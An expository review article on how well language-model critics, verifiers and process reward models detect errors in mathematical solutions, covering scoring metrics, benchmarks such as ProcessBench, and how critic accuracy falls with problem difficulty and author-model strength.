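# Can a language model reliably critique solutions by models as capable as itself or more so? Evidence from harder mathematics

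## What a critique is and how its accuracy is measured

A critic is a language model whose task is to find and report errors in another model's solution to a problem. The model that wrote the solution is the author model. Papers also call the critic a verifier, judge or monitor, and the author a generator or prover.

The arrangement matters in mathematics because models now write proofs faster than people can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors in less than a day. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that human attention is too scarce to sort the good from the bad at this volume. The problem remains even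 if one rejects their broader objection to automated proving, because a referee can spend months on a single paper.

A computer checks every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, a guarantee that proofs in ordinary prose lack. But the computer does not check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, as El Louadi (2026) points out in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. Ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 came with 20.6 megabytes of machine-checked proof and only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, but those statements contained 218 custom definitions that an expert had to read. Four weeks later, experts were still disputing what one of the ten results meant.

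So developers have models do some of the reading. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes a back-and-forth, partly for verification, between ChatGPT and the model that wrote the company's proofs for a set of research-level problems. This is a small example of scalable oversight, the search for ways that people or weaker models can supervise AI systems whose work they could not produce themselves. Supervision is difficult when the author model is at least as capable as its critic, and the strongest existing model can't be checked by a stronger one.

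### Verdict, location and rationale

A full critique has three parts. The verdict states whether the solution is correct, the location states where it first fails, and the rationale states why. An example comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 step-by-step solutions in which experts marked the earliest error. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, reasoned as follows, with the steps numbered from 0:

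- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cos x = cos(180° − x), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

That leads to n = 28, which is wrong. The identity in step 2 lacks a minus sign, because cos(180° − x) equals −cos x. Cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos 28° is about +0.88. The author model should have used cos x = cos(360° − x), which turns 208° into 152°, the right answer.

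A verdict on this solution would be "incorrect". The user would know to discard the solution, but a critic could reach that verdict by guessing. A location would add "step 2", so the user would know which line to read. A rationale would add that the identity is false and give some reason to believe so. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, supplied all three. It tested the identity at x = 30°, found that cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs, and named step 2. Anyone can repeat that test in a few seconds without trusting the critic, which is the main benefit of a rationale for oversight.

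A critique can get some of its three parts right and others wrong. For example, a critic that rejected the same solution because it believed that 568 − 360 is not 208 would be right only in its verdict. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 888 model-written proofs that experts had already analysed. It scored eleven critics first on the verdict alone and then on the verdict together with its reasons. The share of invalid proofs that the critics caught was 12.3 points lower on average under the second rule. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of that model's correct rejections rested on inadequate reasons. Another model compared the critics' reasons with the experts' analyses, and it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

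A critique can also point to an error where there is none. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave seven critics sound solutions to physics questions along with a wrong answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. The critics flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they saw the true answer. In 82.9% of the additional cases, they marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, although it was sound. They seem to have started from the mismatch between the answers and then looked for a step that could explain it.

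### Scoring a critic

Two rates describe a critic's verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed solutions that it rejects. Suppose a test set has 60 correct solutions and 40 flawed ones, and a critic accepts 54 of the correct solutions and rejects 10 of the flawed ones. Its TPR is 90% and its TNR is 25%. Its overall accuracy is 64%, only 4 percentage points higher than that of a critic that accepts everything.

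Researchers therefore combine the two rates in ways that do not depend on the proportion of correct solutions. Balanced accuracy is their average, (TPR + TNR) / 2. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR), which is closer to the lower rate.

| Critic | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
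| Accepts 54 of 60 correct, rejects 10 of 40 flawed | 90 | 25 | 57.5 | 39.1 |
| Accepts 42 of 60 correct, rejects 28 of 40 flawed | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The critic in the third row does better than a coin flip on balanced accuracy but worse on balanced F1. It accepts most solutions, whether or not they are flawed. This over-acceptance is the dangerous failing for oversight, and it shows up in the balanced F1 score.

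*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the score "balanced F1" to distinguish it from the ordinary F1 score used in machine learning. Ordinary F1 combines the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. On the test set above, the critic that accepts everything would get an ordinary F1 of 75 and a balanced F1 of 0. Zheng and colleagues use the balanced version but call it F1.

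ProcessBench counts a flawed solution as caught only if the critic names the exact first faulty step, so chance performance is far below 50. A critic that flagged half of all solutions at random, and picked one of ten steps each time, would catch 5% of the flawed ones and have a balanced F1 of about 9. Strong critics also score lower when they have to locate the error. On the olympiad-style solutions in Hard2Verify, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 89.5 for verdicts on whole solutions and 69.7 when it had to name the first error.

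Papers differ on whether "positive" means a correct solution or an error, so their results are easy to misread when compared. The rates above treat a correct solution as positive, so for Kong and colleagues a "false negative" is a valid proof that the critic rejected. Yeadon and colleagues treat an error as positive, so their false negative is an error that the critic missed. Similarly, "false positive" means a sound step that the critic marked as wrong in *ScalePRM* (2025), but a flawed or incomplete solution that was accepted in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026). Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 are the same under either convention, while ordinary F1, precision and recall change.

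### Where the ground truth comes from

All these scores require knowing which solutions are correct. The easiest way to find out is to compare each final answer with an answer key. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 2,347 mathematics problems, a scale that would be hard to match if experts had to read the solutions.

Answer matching misses faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a model that solved a wrong equation, got x = −827, and in the next line stated x = 73, which was correct. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents further cases from olympiad problems. The experts who labelled ProcessBench found errors in 3.5% of the grade-school solutions with correct final answers, and in 51.8% of such solutions in the hardest olympiad set. Answer matching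 penalizes a critic for rightly rejecting these solutions, and the penalty grows as the problems get harder.

The answer key may also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. And most proof problems have no final answer to compare with a key.

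The alternative is to pay experts to read the steps. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three people with doctoral-level mathematics, added up to two more if they disagreed, and kept the solution once three gave the same label. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed. Annotators had the most trouble agreeing on the hardest problems, so the remaining set probably leans towards errors that are easy to agree about. The annotators also had reference solutions, because they hesitated without them, but the critics in the test did not.

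People agree much more often on whether a solution contains an error than on where the error is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error and 43% of the time on the exact step. A critic marked wrong for naming a different step than the annotators did may therefore sometimes be right.

Part of the disagreement is about the rules for marking errors. In the cosine example, step 3 is true, since cosine is an even function, but it builds on a false line. Pandit and colleagues would mark it wrong, because their annotators fail every step that derives from an earlier mistake. The question doesn't arise in ProcessBench, where a critic only has to find the first error. Kong and colleagues object that the first error is often a trivial slip and the real failure comes later, so their experts read to the end and separate fatal errors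 from recoverable ones. This looks like the better rule for long proofs, though it is also the most expensive.

A third kind of ground truth is the expert's grade. Olympiad markers give up to 7 points, and on the version of the scale in *RefGrader* (2025) a 5 means a correct main idea with one small but real flaw. A grade shows how close a solution is to being correct, which a verdict cannot. It does not locate the error, and someone has to decide which grades count as correct before computing a TPR or TNR. Grades also help to show which kinds of mistake a model misses. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined 50 solutions on which its model grader had differed from the experts by two points or more. The grader had given high marks to some solutions that followed the structure of the marking scheme, including the expected lemmas, but made a false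 central claim.

### Critics that score and critics that reason

Two kinds of system critique solutions. One is the process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution, usually without explanation. Zheng and colleagues made a PRM by replacing a language model's output layer with a classifier and training it on steps that people had labelled. If a PRM gives graded scores, the user sets a threshold, and the first step that scores below it counts as the location of the error.

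Human labels are expensive, so many PRMs learn instead from an estimate of how often a model that continues from a given step reaches the correct final answer. Pandit and colleagues criticise this because it measures whether a step could lead to the right answer rather than whether the step is valid. A false step will look valid if the author model tends to recover from it.

The other kind is a general language model that reasons in words before it gives a verdict. The standard prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), which is typical, requires a written analysis that points out any flaws, followed by one word, CORRECT or INCORRECT. Under another prompt in the same paper, the critic must pretend not to know much mathematics and must never fill a gap itself. Instructions like these can make a lenient critic strict, so differences between studies may come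 partly from the wording of their prompts. In ProcessBench, the best critics of this kind found errors more accurately than the PRMs of the time, and only critics of this kind give a rationale that a person can check.

### What varies between experiments

Tests can differ in the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the author model and the strength of the critic. Zhou and colleagues measure all three with the pass rate, the share of attempts that reach the right answer. They had fifteen models attempt each problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty is the average pass rate over all the models, so a high number means an easy problem. An author model's strength is its average pass rate over all the problems. The critic's strength is its own pass rate when it solves the problems itself. On this measure, an author model is at least as capable as its critic when its pass rate equals or exceeds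 the critic's.

The three tend to change together, so comparisons between benchmarks can mislead. ProcessBench uses solutions to school and olympiad problems by open models from 2024, whereas Hard2Verify uses solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A critic may do worse on Hard2Verify because the mathematics is harder or because the models that wrote the solutions are stronger. Proofs add another difficulty because no answer key can supply the pass rate. Kong and colleagues rated their author models with an automatic checker that they had trained on about 2,000 expert annotations, so even their measure of an author's strength depends on a critic.

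## How error-finding falls from school problems to olympiad problems

Critics become less accurate as the mathematics gets harder. ProcessBench, released in December 2024, was the first large measurement of this decline. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, divided into four subsets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (high-school competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both mostly olympiad problems). The table gives the balanced F1 that Zheng and colleagues measured for six critics, the last two of which are PRMs.

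| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, lost 12% of its score between GSM8K and Omni-MATH. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B lost about a third. Five of the six PRMs lost between 50% and 70%. The sixth, which Zheng and colleagues trained on human-labelled steps, lost 35%.

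QwQ-32B-Preview also reasons at length, but its score still fell 30% from school problems to olympiad problems. The table's scores for open language models, including QwQ, use a majority vote over eight critiques. With a single critique, QwQ scored lower, at 34.6 on both olympiad subsets.

A critic's balanced F1 can fall because it finds fewer errors or because it accepts fewer correct solutions. Qwen2.5-72B found the first error in 62.8% of flawed solutions on GSM8K but only 36.6% on Omni-MATH, though it still accepted nearly all correct solutions (96.9% and 90.9%). GPT-4o got worse at both tasks. It found the first error in 70.0% of flawed solutions on GSM8K and 45.2% on Omni-MATH, and its acceptance of correct solutions fell from 91.2% to 65.6%. On Omni-MATH, a supervisor relying on either model would let bad solutions through, and one relying on GPT-4o would also reject about a third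 of the good ones.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the two kinds of mistake under-critical and over-critical, and examines how a newer small model, Qwen3-8B, makes them. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The critic repeated the solution's figures without recalculating and approved the step. In another case, it rejected a correct area calculation over which side of the rectangle counted as the length. Critiques like these suggest that the critic reached its verdict before writing the analysis.

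### Later results on the same benchmark

The critics in the table are now two years old. Newer reasoning models are much better at judging whether a solution is correct, but not clearly better at finding the exact step where it goes wrong. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, tested gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with a majority vote over eight critiques. They report an ordinary F1, but the rates below can be calculated from their accuracy figures and subset sizes. The rates in the last two rows are approximate.

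| gpt-oss-120b on ProcessBench | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 99.5% | 92.1% | 85.1% | 83.4% |
| Flawed solutions rejected | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Flawed solutions with the first error named | 84% | 87% | 80% | 75% |

This critic rejected almost every flawed solution, however hard the problem. On harder problems, though, it accepted a smaller share of correct solutions and identified the faulty step less often. When it had to locate the exact error, its balanced F1 works out to about 91 on GSM8K and 79 on Omni-MATH, slightly below o1-mini's scores from 2024. The ordinary F1 makes the decline look much steeper, from 91.9 to 63.5, mainly because correct solutions make up 48% of GSM8K and only 24% of Omni-MATH.

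The critic had reference answers in this test, but they made little difference. Over the whole benchmark, its judgments were exactly right for 83.3% of solutions with them and 84.7% without. The prompt may matter more. It warned that errors can be very subtle and ruled out guessing without proof, so gpt-oss-120b may have rejected some correct solutions because the prompt was so strict. Other rejected solutions that the annotators marked correct may contain real errors they missed.

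Wu and colleagues conclude that ProcessBench is saturated because the models that wrote its solutions answered without long reasoning and so made elementary mistakes. They built a second test of 2,202 solutions by newer reasoning models, on problems from school to undergraduate level. Without reference answers, gpt-oss-120b gave the right verdict on 75.6% of these solutions, compared with 96.2% on ProcessBench. The stronger solution writers probably explain only part of the drop. Most of the solutions sent for annotation had received inconsistent verdicts from an earlier critic, so the test likely has a high share of hard cases. Pandit and colleagues avoid the saturation in another way, by collecting frontier models' solutions to olympiad problems.

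When a model fails to name the faulty step, it often names one next to it. On Omni-MATH, gpt-oss-120b was exactly right on 76.9% of all solutions, within one step on 85.8%, and right about the verdict on 95.4%. Answers that were one step off account for nearly half of the gap between location and verdict. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) separates the step where an error begins from the later step where it shows. A critic that names the later step has found a real sign of the error, but ProcessBench counts its answer as a failure.

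Smaller critics have trouble locating errors even when they do not have to decide whether one exists. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave two open models only flawed solutions and asked them to name the first wrong step. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 52% of the GSM8K solutions and 33% of the Omni-MATH ones, and Mistral-Small-24B on 49% and 32%. A rule that uses only a step's position, not its content, would score about 19% and 23%. Reading the mathematics therefore gained the models about 30 percentage points over this rule on GSM8K, but only about 10 on Omni-MATH.

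With training, a critic need not get worse at finding errors as problems go from school to olympiad level. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM with 14 billion parameters that writes out its reasons and sees the later steps of a solution before it judges an earlier one. It scored 74.7, 79.3, 73.9 and 75.3 on the four subsets. The scores are level partly because it did poorly on GSM8K, where it found 62.3% of the errors, fewer than GPT-4o had. But it found 72.5% of the errors on Omni-MATH, which has olympiad problems.

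Other trained critics have scored lower on the olympiad subsets or overall. A PRM in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), trained only on whether final answers were right, scored 65.7 on GSM8K and 19.9 on Omni-MATH. The two critics in *RefCritic* (2025) averaged 68 and 77 over the four subsets. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues still listed o1-mini's average of 87.9 as the highest score, but their comparison includes none of the current frontier models. ProcessBench is now used mainly to evaluate small trained critics.

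### Correcting a flawed solution

A critique can also be judged by whether it leads to a better solution. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to criticise a solution step by step and then repair it, and scored only the repaired answer. They had reason to distrust verdicts, because when graduate students read 100 critiques of solutions to MATH problems, 26% of the critiques had the right verdict but a poor analysis.

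In one of their experiments, every solution was wrong, so a critic that approved one was always mistaken. The table shows how often three models corrected the solutions and how often the same models solved problems from these datasets unaided.

| Model | Task | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Repair | 85.3% | 47.0% | 18.7% |
| | Solve | 93.4% | 65.3% | 31.1% |
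| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Repair | 79.5% | 51.1% | 19.5% |
| | Solve | 96.7% | 82.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Repair | 74.0% | 51.9% | 18.0% |
| | Solve | 95.6% | 86.9% | 47.6% |

Tang and colleagues read the low scores on the hardest sets as a sign of limited critique abilities. The fall from about 80% to under 20% is much steeper than any fall among the language models in the ProcessBench table, but it overstates the loss in error-finding. To repair a solution, a model has to find the error and then solve the rest of the problem. Suppose a critic finds the errors in 60% of a set of olympiad solutions and can correctly complete 30% of those solutions. It will repair only 18% of the set. The unaided solve rates show that the second step alone became much harder.

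The repair rates fell faster than the solve rates, but this does not clearly show that error-finding declined as well, because the two rates are only loosely comparable. Tang and colleagues dropped every problem that all the solution-writing models had solved, and they preferred wrong solutions from the strongest model that had failed. The problems in the repair test are therefore likely to be harder than those in the solving test. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were also among the models that wrote the solutions, so they may sometimes have been repairing their own wrong solutions.

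The main experiment mixed correct and wrong solutions in equal numbers, so a critic that changed nothing would score 50%. On GSM8K, all six models raised the share of correct answers to at least 84%. On OlympiadBench, four of the six lowered it. Llama-3.1-70B finished with 40.8% correct and GPT-4o with 45.3%, because both spoiled more correct solutions than they repaired. The best result was o1-mini's 57.3%.

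### What else changes between the subsets

The subsets of ProcessBench differ in more than difficulty, and each difference could affect the scores, so harder mathematics may not be the only reason the scores fall. The table is based on the counts that Zheng and colleagues published.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps, flawed solutions | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
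| Average steps, correct solutions | 5.1 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Flawed solutions written by the four weakest authors | 46% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Solutions with right answers that contain an error | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| Flawed solutions that have right answers | 3% | 16% | 24% | 34% |
| Flawed solutions on which the first three annotators agreed | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |

The models that wrote the solutions differ between the school and olympiad subsets. Zheng and colleagues left four models out of the olympiad subsets because those models solved too few of the problems. These four, two of which have only 1.5 billion parameters, wrote almost half of the flawed GSM8K solutions. Compared with GSM8K, OlympiadBench therefore has both harder problems and solutions written by stronger models.

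This could push the scores either way. Stronger models may make subtler mistakes, but Tang and colleagues expected these models' wrong solutions to be easier to criticise because they contain more reasoning to check. In their example, the problem is to find the probability that three tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than two heads, which is 1/2. A very small model answered 1/6 with a vague mention of the binomial coefficient. A much larger one listed the outcomes with no heads and with one head, wrongly added the three with exactly two heads, and got 7/8. The larger model's error is easy to point to, while the small model's solution has hardly any reasoning to check. Settling the question takes a controlled study that separately varies the problem and the model solving it, rather than a comparison of datasets.

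The labels also become less certain on harder problems. The first three annotators agreed on two thirds of the flawed GSM8K solutions and on fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. Even for correct solutions, their agreement fell from 95.9% to 80.1%. Critics will therefore lose more points for defensible answers on the olympiad subsets, so part of the measured decline is due to label uncertainty.

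Zheng and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of solutions, which probably has the opposite effect, because the discarded solutions may include those to especially challenging problems. If so, the remaining olympiad solutions are easier to judge than typical ones, and the true decline could be larger than the measured one. Nobody has measured how far the two effects cancel out.

### Right answers reached by flawed reasoning

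Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing an error rose with difficulty for every model that wrote them, and no model was notably worse than the rest. A likely reason is that many olympiad problems ask for a number that one can guess. A model asked for the largest n with some property can try small cases, see a pattern and state the right value without proving that no larger n works. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to count missing justifications as errors but did not record the type of each error, so it is unknown how many of these solutions contain a false statement and how many are only incomplete.

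A critic can often judge a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing the final answers. On GSM8K, 97% of the flawed solutions have wrong answers, so a critic that solves the problems correctly would catch nearly all of them without reading the reasoning. On Omni-MATH, the same method would miss a third of the flawed solutions even if the critic solved every problem, because their final answers are correct. Good scores on school problems may therefore come partly from comparing answers, which helps less on olympiad problems and not at all on proofs that have no final answer.

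Right answers reached through faulty steps also spoil the training of PRMs that learn from final answers. A right answer is good evidence of sound steps when 3.5% of solutions with right answers contain an error, but poor evidence when half of them do. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* lists this as a limitation of its own method, and Zheng and colleagues suggest it as one reason why the PRMs of 2024 did so badly on the olympiad subsets. The same weakness affects models trained to solve problems with rewards only for right answers, since the reward is the same whether or not the argument holds.

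Newer reasoning models still produce such solutions. Wu and colleagues ran their critic on 674,000 mathematical solutions by DeepSeek-R1 from a public training set whose compilers had checked only the final answers. The critic flagged 53,700. Experts read 50 of the flagged solutions and agreed with the critic on 44, which implies that about 7% of the whole set is flawed. Among the 50 solutions, 24 contained logical errors, ten altered the problem and nine added a false condition. The 7% cannot be compared with the ProcessBench figures, because the mix of problems is different and the estimate leaves out errors the critic missed.

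### The effect of length

Longer solutions are harder to judge even if each step is equally easy to check. Suppose a critic wrongly objects to a sound step with probability p, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. It then accepts a correct solution of n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p = 2%, it accepts a correct 8-step proof with probability 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85 and a correct 40-step proof with probability 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45. To accept the 40-step proof with probability 0.85, the critic would have to lower p to about 0.4%.

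The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the decline on ProcessBench comes from solution length. GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of the correct GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, so its false-alarm rate was about 1.8% per step. At that rate it would have accepted about 85% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps, but it accepted only 58.4%. Length therefore accounts for about 6 of the 33 points it lost, and the rest must come from other differences between the subsets. For o1-mini the formula gives 96.4% on OlympiadBench, and it actually accepted 95.6%, so length could explain most of its much smaller loss.

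A real critic's mistakes are not independent. A critic that misunderstands a definition may object to every step that uses it, which concentrates its false alarms in a few solutions. More long proofs then pass without a false alarm than the formula predicts. A critic that reads the whole solution can also withdraw an early objection after reading how a later step uses the result.

Length also lowers a critic's accuracy on flawed solutions. To identify the first error, a critic must accept every sound step before it and then detect the error itself. A critic that detects 80% of errors and has the same 2% false-alarm rate per step will identify the first error 74% of the time if it follows 4 sound steps, but only 53% of the time if it follows 20. The effect on ProcessBench is limited because most errors come early, typically within the first six steps even in the olympiad subsets.

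By contrast, a bare verdict of "incorrect" is easier to get right by accident when the solution is longer. A critic that overlooks the real error in an 8-step solution still has a 13% chance of objecting to another step and so rejecting the solution. In a 40-step proof, the chance is about 55%. High rejection rates on long proofs can therefore include many rejections for the wrong reason, which we can detect only by checking the error location or rationale the critic gives.

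## Separating problem difficulty, the author's strength and the critic's strength

Researchers can vary these factors separately with a grid, in which several models solve the same problems and several models judge the solutions.

In an early study, *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM-2 models as both authors and critics. Models of five sizes answered grade-school math problems from GSM8K, coding tasks and general-knowledge questions. For each problem and author, the researchers kept one right solution and one wrong one. They chose the wrong solution from those that reached the author's most common wrong answer, because frequent mistakes tend to be convincing. PaLM-2 models of different sizes then judged the solutions. Larger critics were generally good at judging the work of smaller authors, which Luo and colleagues attributed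 to smaller models making more obvious errors. Critics of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing.

They also found that critics were less accurate on problems a model was uncertain about. To measure uncertainty, they sampled 64 answers to each problem and divided the count of the second most common answer by the count of the most common one. Counts of 30 and 27 give 0.9, which indicates high uncertainty, while counts of 60 and 2 give 0.03.

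The 2023 grid already suggested that all three factors affect a critic's accuracy. But it recorded only overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether a critic fails by passing flawed solutions or by rejecting correct ones. The PaLM-2 models had also not been trained to follow instructions.

### Fifteen models judging one another

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou et al., September 2025, revised 2026) separated the two kinds of failure. Each of its fifteen models served as both author and critic. Fourteen are open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the fifteenth is GPT-4o. The models worked on 2,347 mathematics problems, ranging from GSM8K to olympiad questions, as well as 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning about short texts or science.

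As a formula, their measure of a problem's difficulty is:

d(x) = (1/15) × Σ p(G, x)

Here p(G, x) is author G's pass rate on problem x over 64 attempts. A problem that five models always solve and the other ten never solve has d = 0.33.

For each problem, critics judged eight of each author's 64 solutions, four correct and four incorrect where the author had produced enough of both. A weak author's few correct solutions come mostly from easy problems, so to compare authors fairly, the researchers measured the acceptance of correct solutions (TPR) only on problems that every author had solved at least once. They measured the rejection of flawed solutions (TNR) only on problems that every author had failed at least once. For each of these problems, they randomly picked one solution per author, correct for TPR and flawed for TNR, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. Strong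 and weak authors therefore contributed the same number of solutions to the same problems.

### Harder problems and the rejection of correct solutions

Zhou and colleagues split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. Critics accepted a steadily larger share of correct solutions as the problems got easier, across model families and in all three subject areas. The share of flawed solutions that critics rejected did not vary consistently with difficulty.

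In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic grading, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the study's wrongful rejection rate was 49.0% in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest.

One cause is that critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the colour that Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. The fifteen author models got this right in 7.5% of their attempts. GPT-4o had to judge a solution in which Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer, and rejected it. GPT-4o argued that Bob has to return one specific ball out of the six and gave the probability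 as 1/5, although its argument would give 1/6.

To see how common such cases are, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to check GPT-4o's critiques of 5,000 correct solutions at each level of difficulty. It checked whether GPT-4o had worked out any of the answer itself and, if so, whether that work contained a mistake. On hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found such mistakes in 39.1% of the critiques that wrongly rejected a solution.

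Re-solving would also explain why difficulty affects one rate and not the other. Take a critic that does nothing except solve the problem and compare final answers. It solves the problem with probability s, and when it and the author are both wrong, their answers coincide with probability c. Then:

TPR = s

TNR = 1 − (1 − s) × c

With c = 0.1, a drop in s from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers the TPR from 90% to 30%, but the TNR only from 99% to 93%. A critic whose own answer is wrong still rejects most other wrong answers, because they differ from its own.

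The same arithmetic explains why critics did worse than a coin flip on the hardest language questions. Some of these questions have three options. A critic that always picks a wrong option rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. Mathematics problems have too many possible wrong answers for this to happen.

However, mistakes in re-solving the problem appeared in fewer than half of the wrongful rejections. Some of the other rejections may have been justified, since answer matching counts a solution with flawed reasoning as correct if its final answer is right. Such solutions are more common on hard problems, so they must account for some of the fall in acceptance. They can't account for all of it, because GPT-4o also accepted fewer correct solutions on the harder subsets of ProcessBench, where experts had checked every step.

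The fall in acceptance also appeared when the critic was Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, and when the critic was prompted to solve the problem first or to grade step by step. It also appeared when difficulty was measured without an answer key, by how widely eight answers from a small model disagreed.

The finding that the rejection of flawed solutions shows no trend with difficulty is less secure. When the researchers let Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reason at length before judging, both models rejected more flawed solutions on easier problems. Difficulty seems to affect both rates for critics of this kind, which now lead the benchmarks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested eight language-model judges on graduate-level science questions and also found a link between difficulty and both kinds of mistake. Difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the judges' acceptance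 of right answers and 0.65 with their acceptance of wrong ones.

### Stronger authors and the acceptance of flawed solutions

Critics catch a much smaller share of wrong solutions when the author is stronger, but the author's strength has little effect on whether they accept correct ones. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

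Qwen3-32B is the stronger of the two Qwen models at mathematics, so here the critic is judging an author stronger than itself. Even if the critic accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy on that author would be 58.5%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing, and its balanced F1 would be 29. With Llama-3.1-8B as the author, these upper limits are 84% and 81.

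Nearly every critic in the grid, including the strongest, rejected fewer flawed solutions as the authors got stronger. A critic therefore loses accuracy as the author improves, even while the critic is still the stronger model.

One problem from the study shows how this can happen. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The sum is even if both choose 2, which has probability 1/36, or if both choose an odd prime, which has probability 25/36. The answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

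Llama-3.1-8B listed the possible cases correctly and noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B, as the critic, identified the contradiction and calculated the correct answer, 13/18. On the same problem, GPT-4o wrote early on that both numbers must be odd, which leaves out 2 + 2, and calculated 25/36 with no further errors. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false statement in its critique and accepted the solution, although it had found the right answer when critiquing Llama's.

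The researchers then checked a large sample of wrong solutions for surface errors, which they defined as self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or elementary mathematics, and missing final answers. Wrong solutions by stronger authors contained such errors less often. This fits the explanation that strong authors' mistakes are harder to see, but it does not show how much the decline in surface errors contributes to the fall in rejection. A more direct test would compare how often critics reject a single author's wrong solutions with and without surface errors.

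Mistakes in the answer key could exaggerate the effect, but they cannot explain a fall as large as the one from 68% to 17%. If the key is wrong, a strong author's correct solution is marked wrong, and a critic that accepts it appears to have missed an error. Such cases are more likely when the problems are restricted to those that every author failed at least once, since even the best author will keep "failing" a problem with a faulty key. But three quarters of the Qwen3-32B solutions marked wrong would have to be correct for the critic's true rejection rate to be 68%. If a fifth of them were correct, the true rate would be about 21%.

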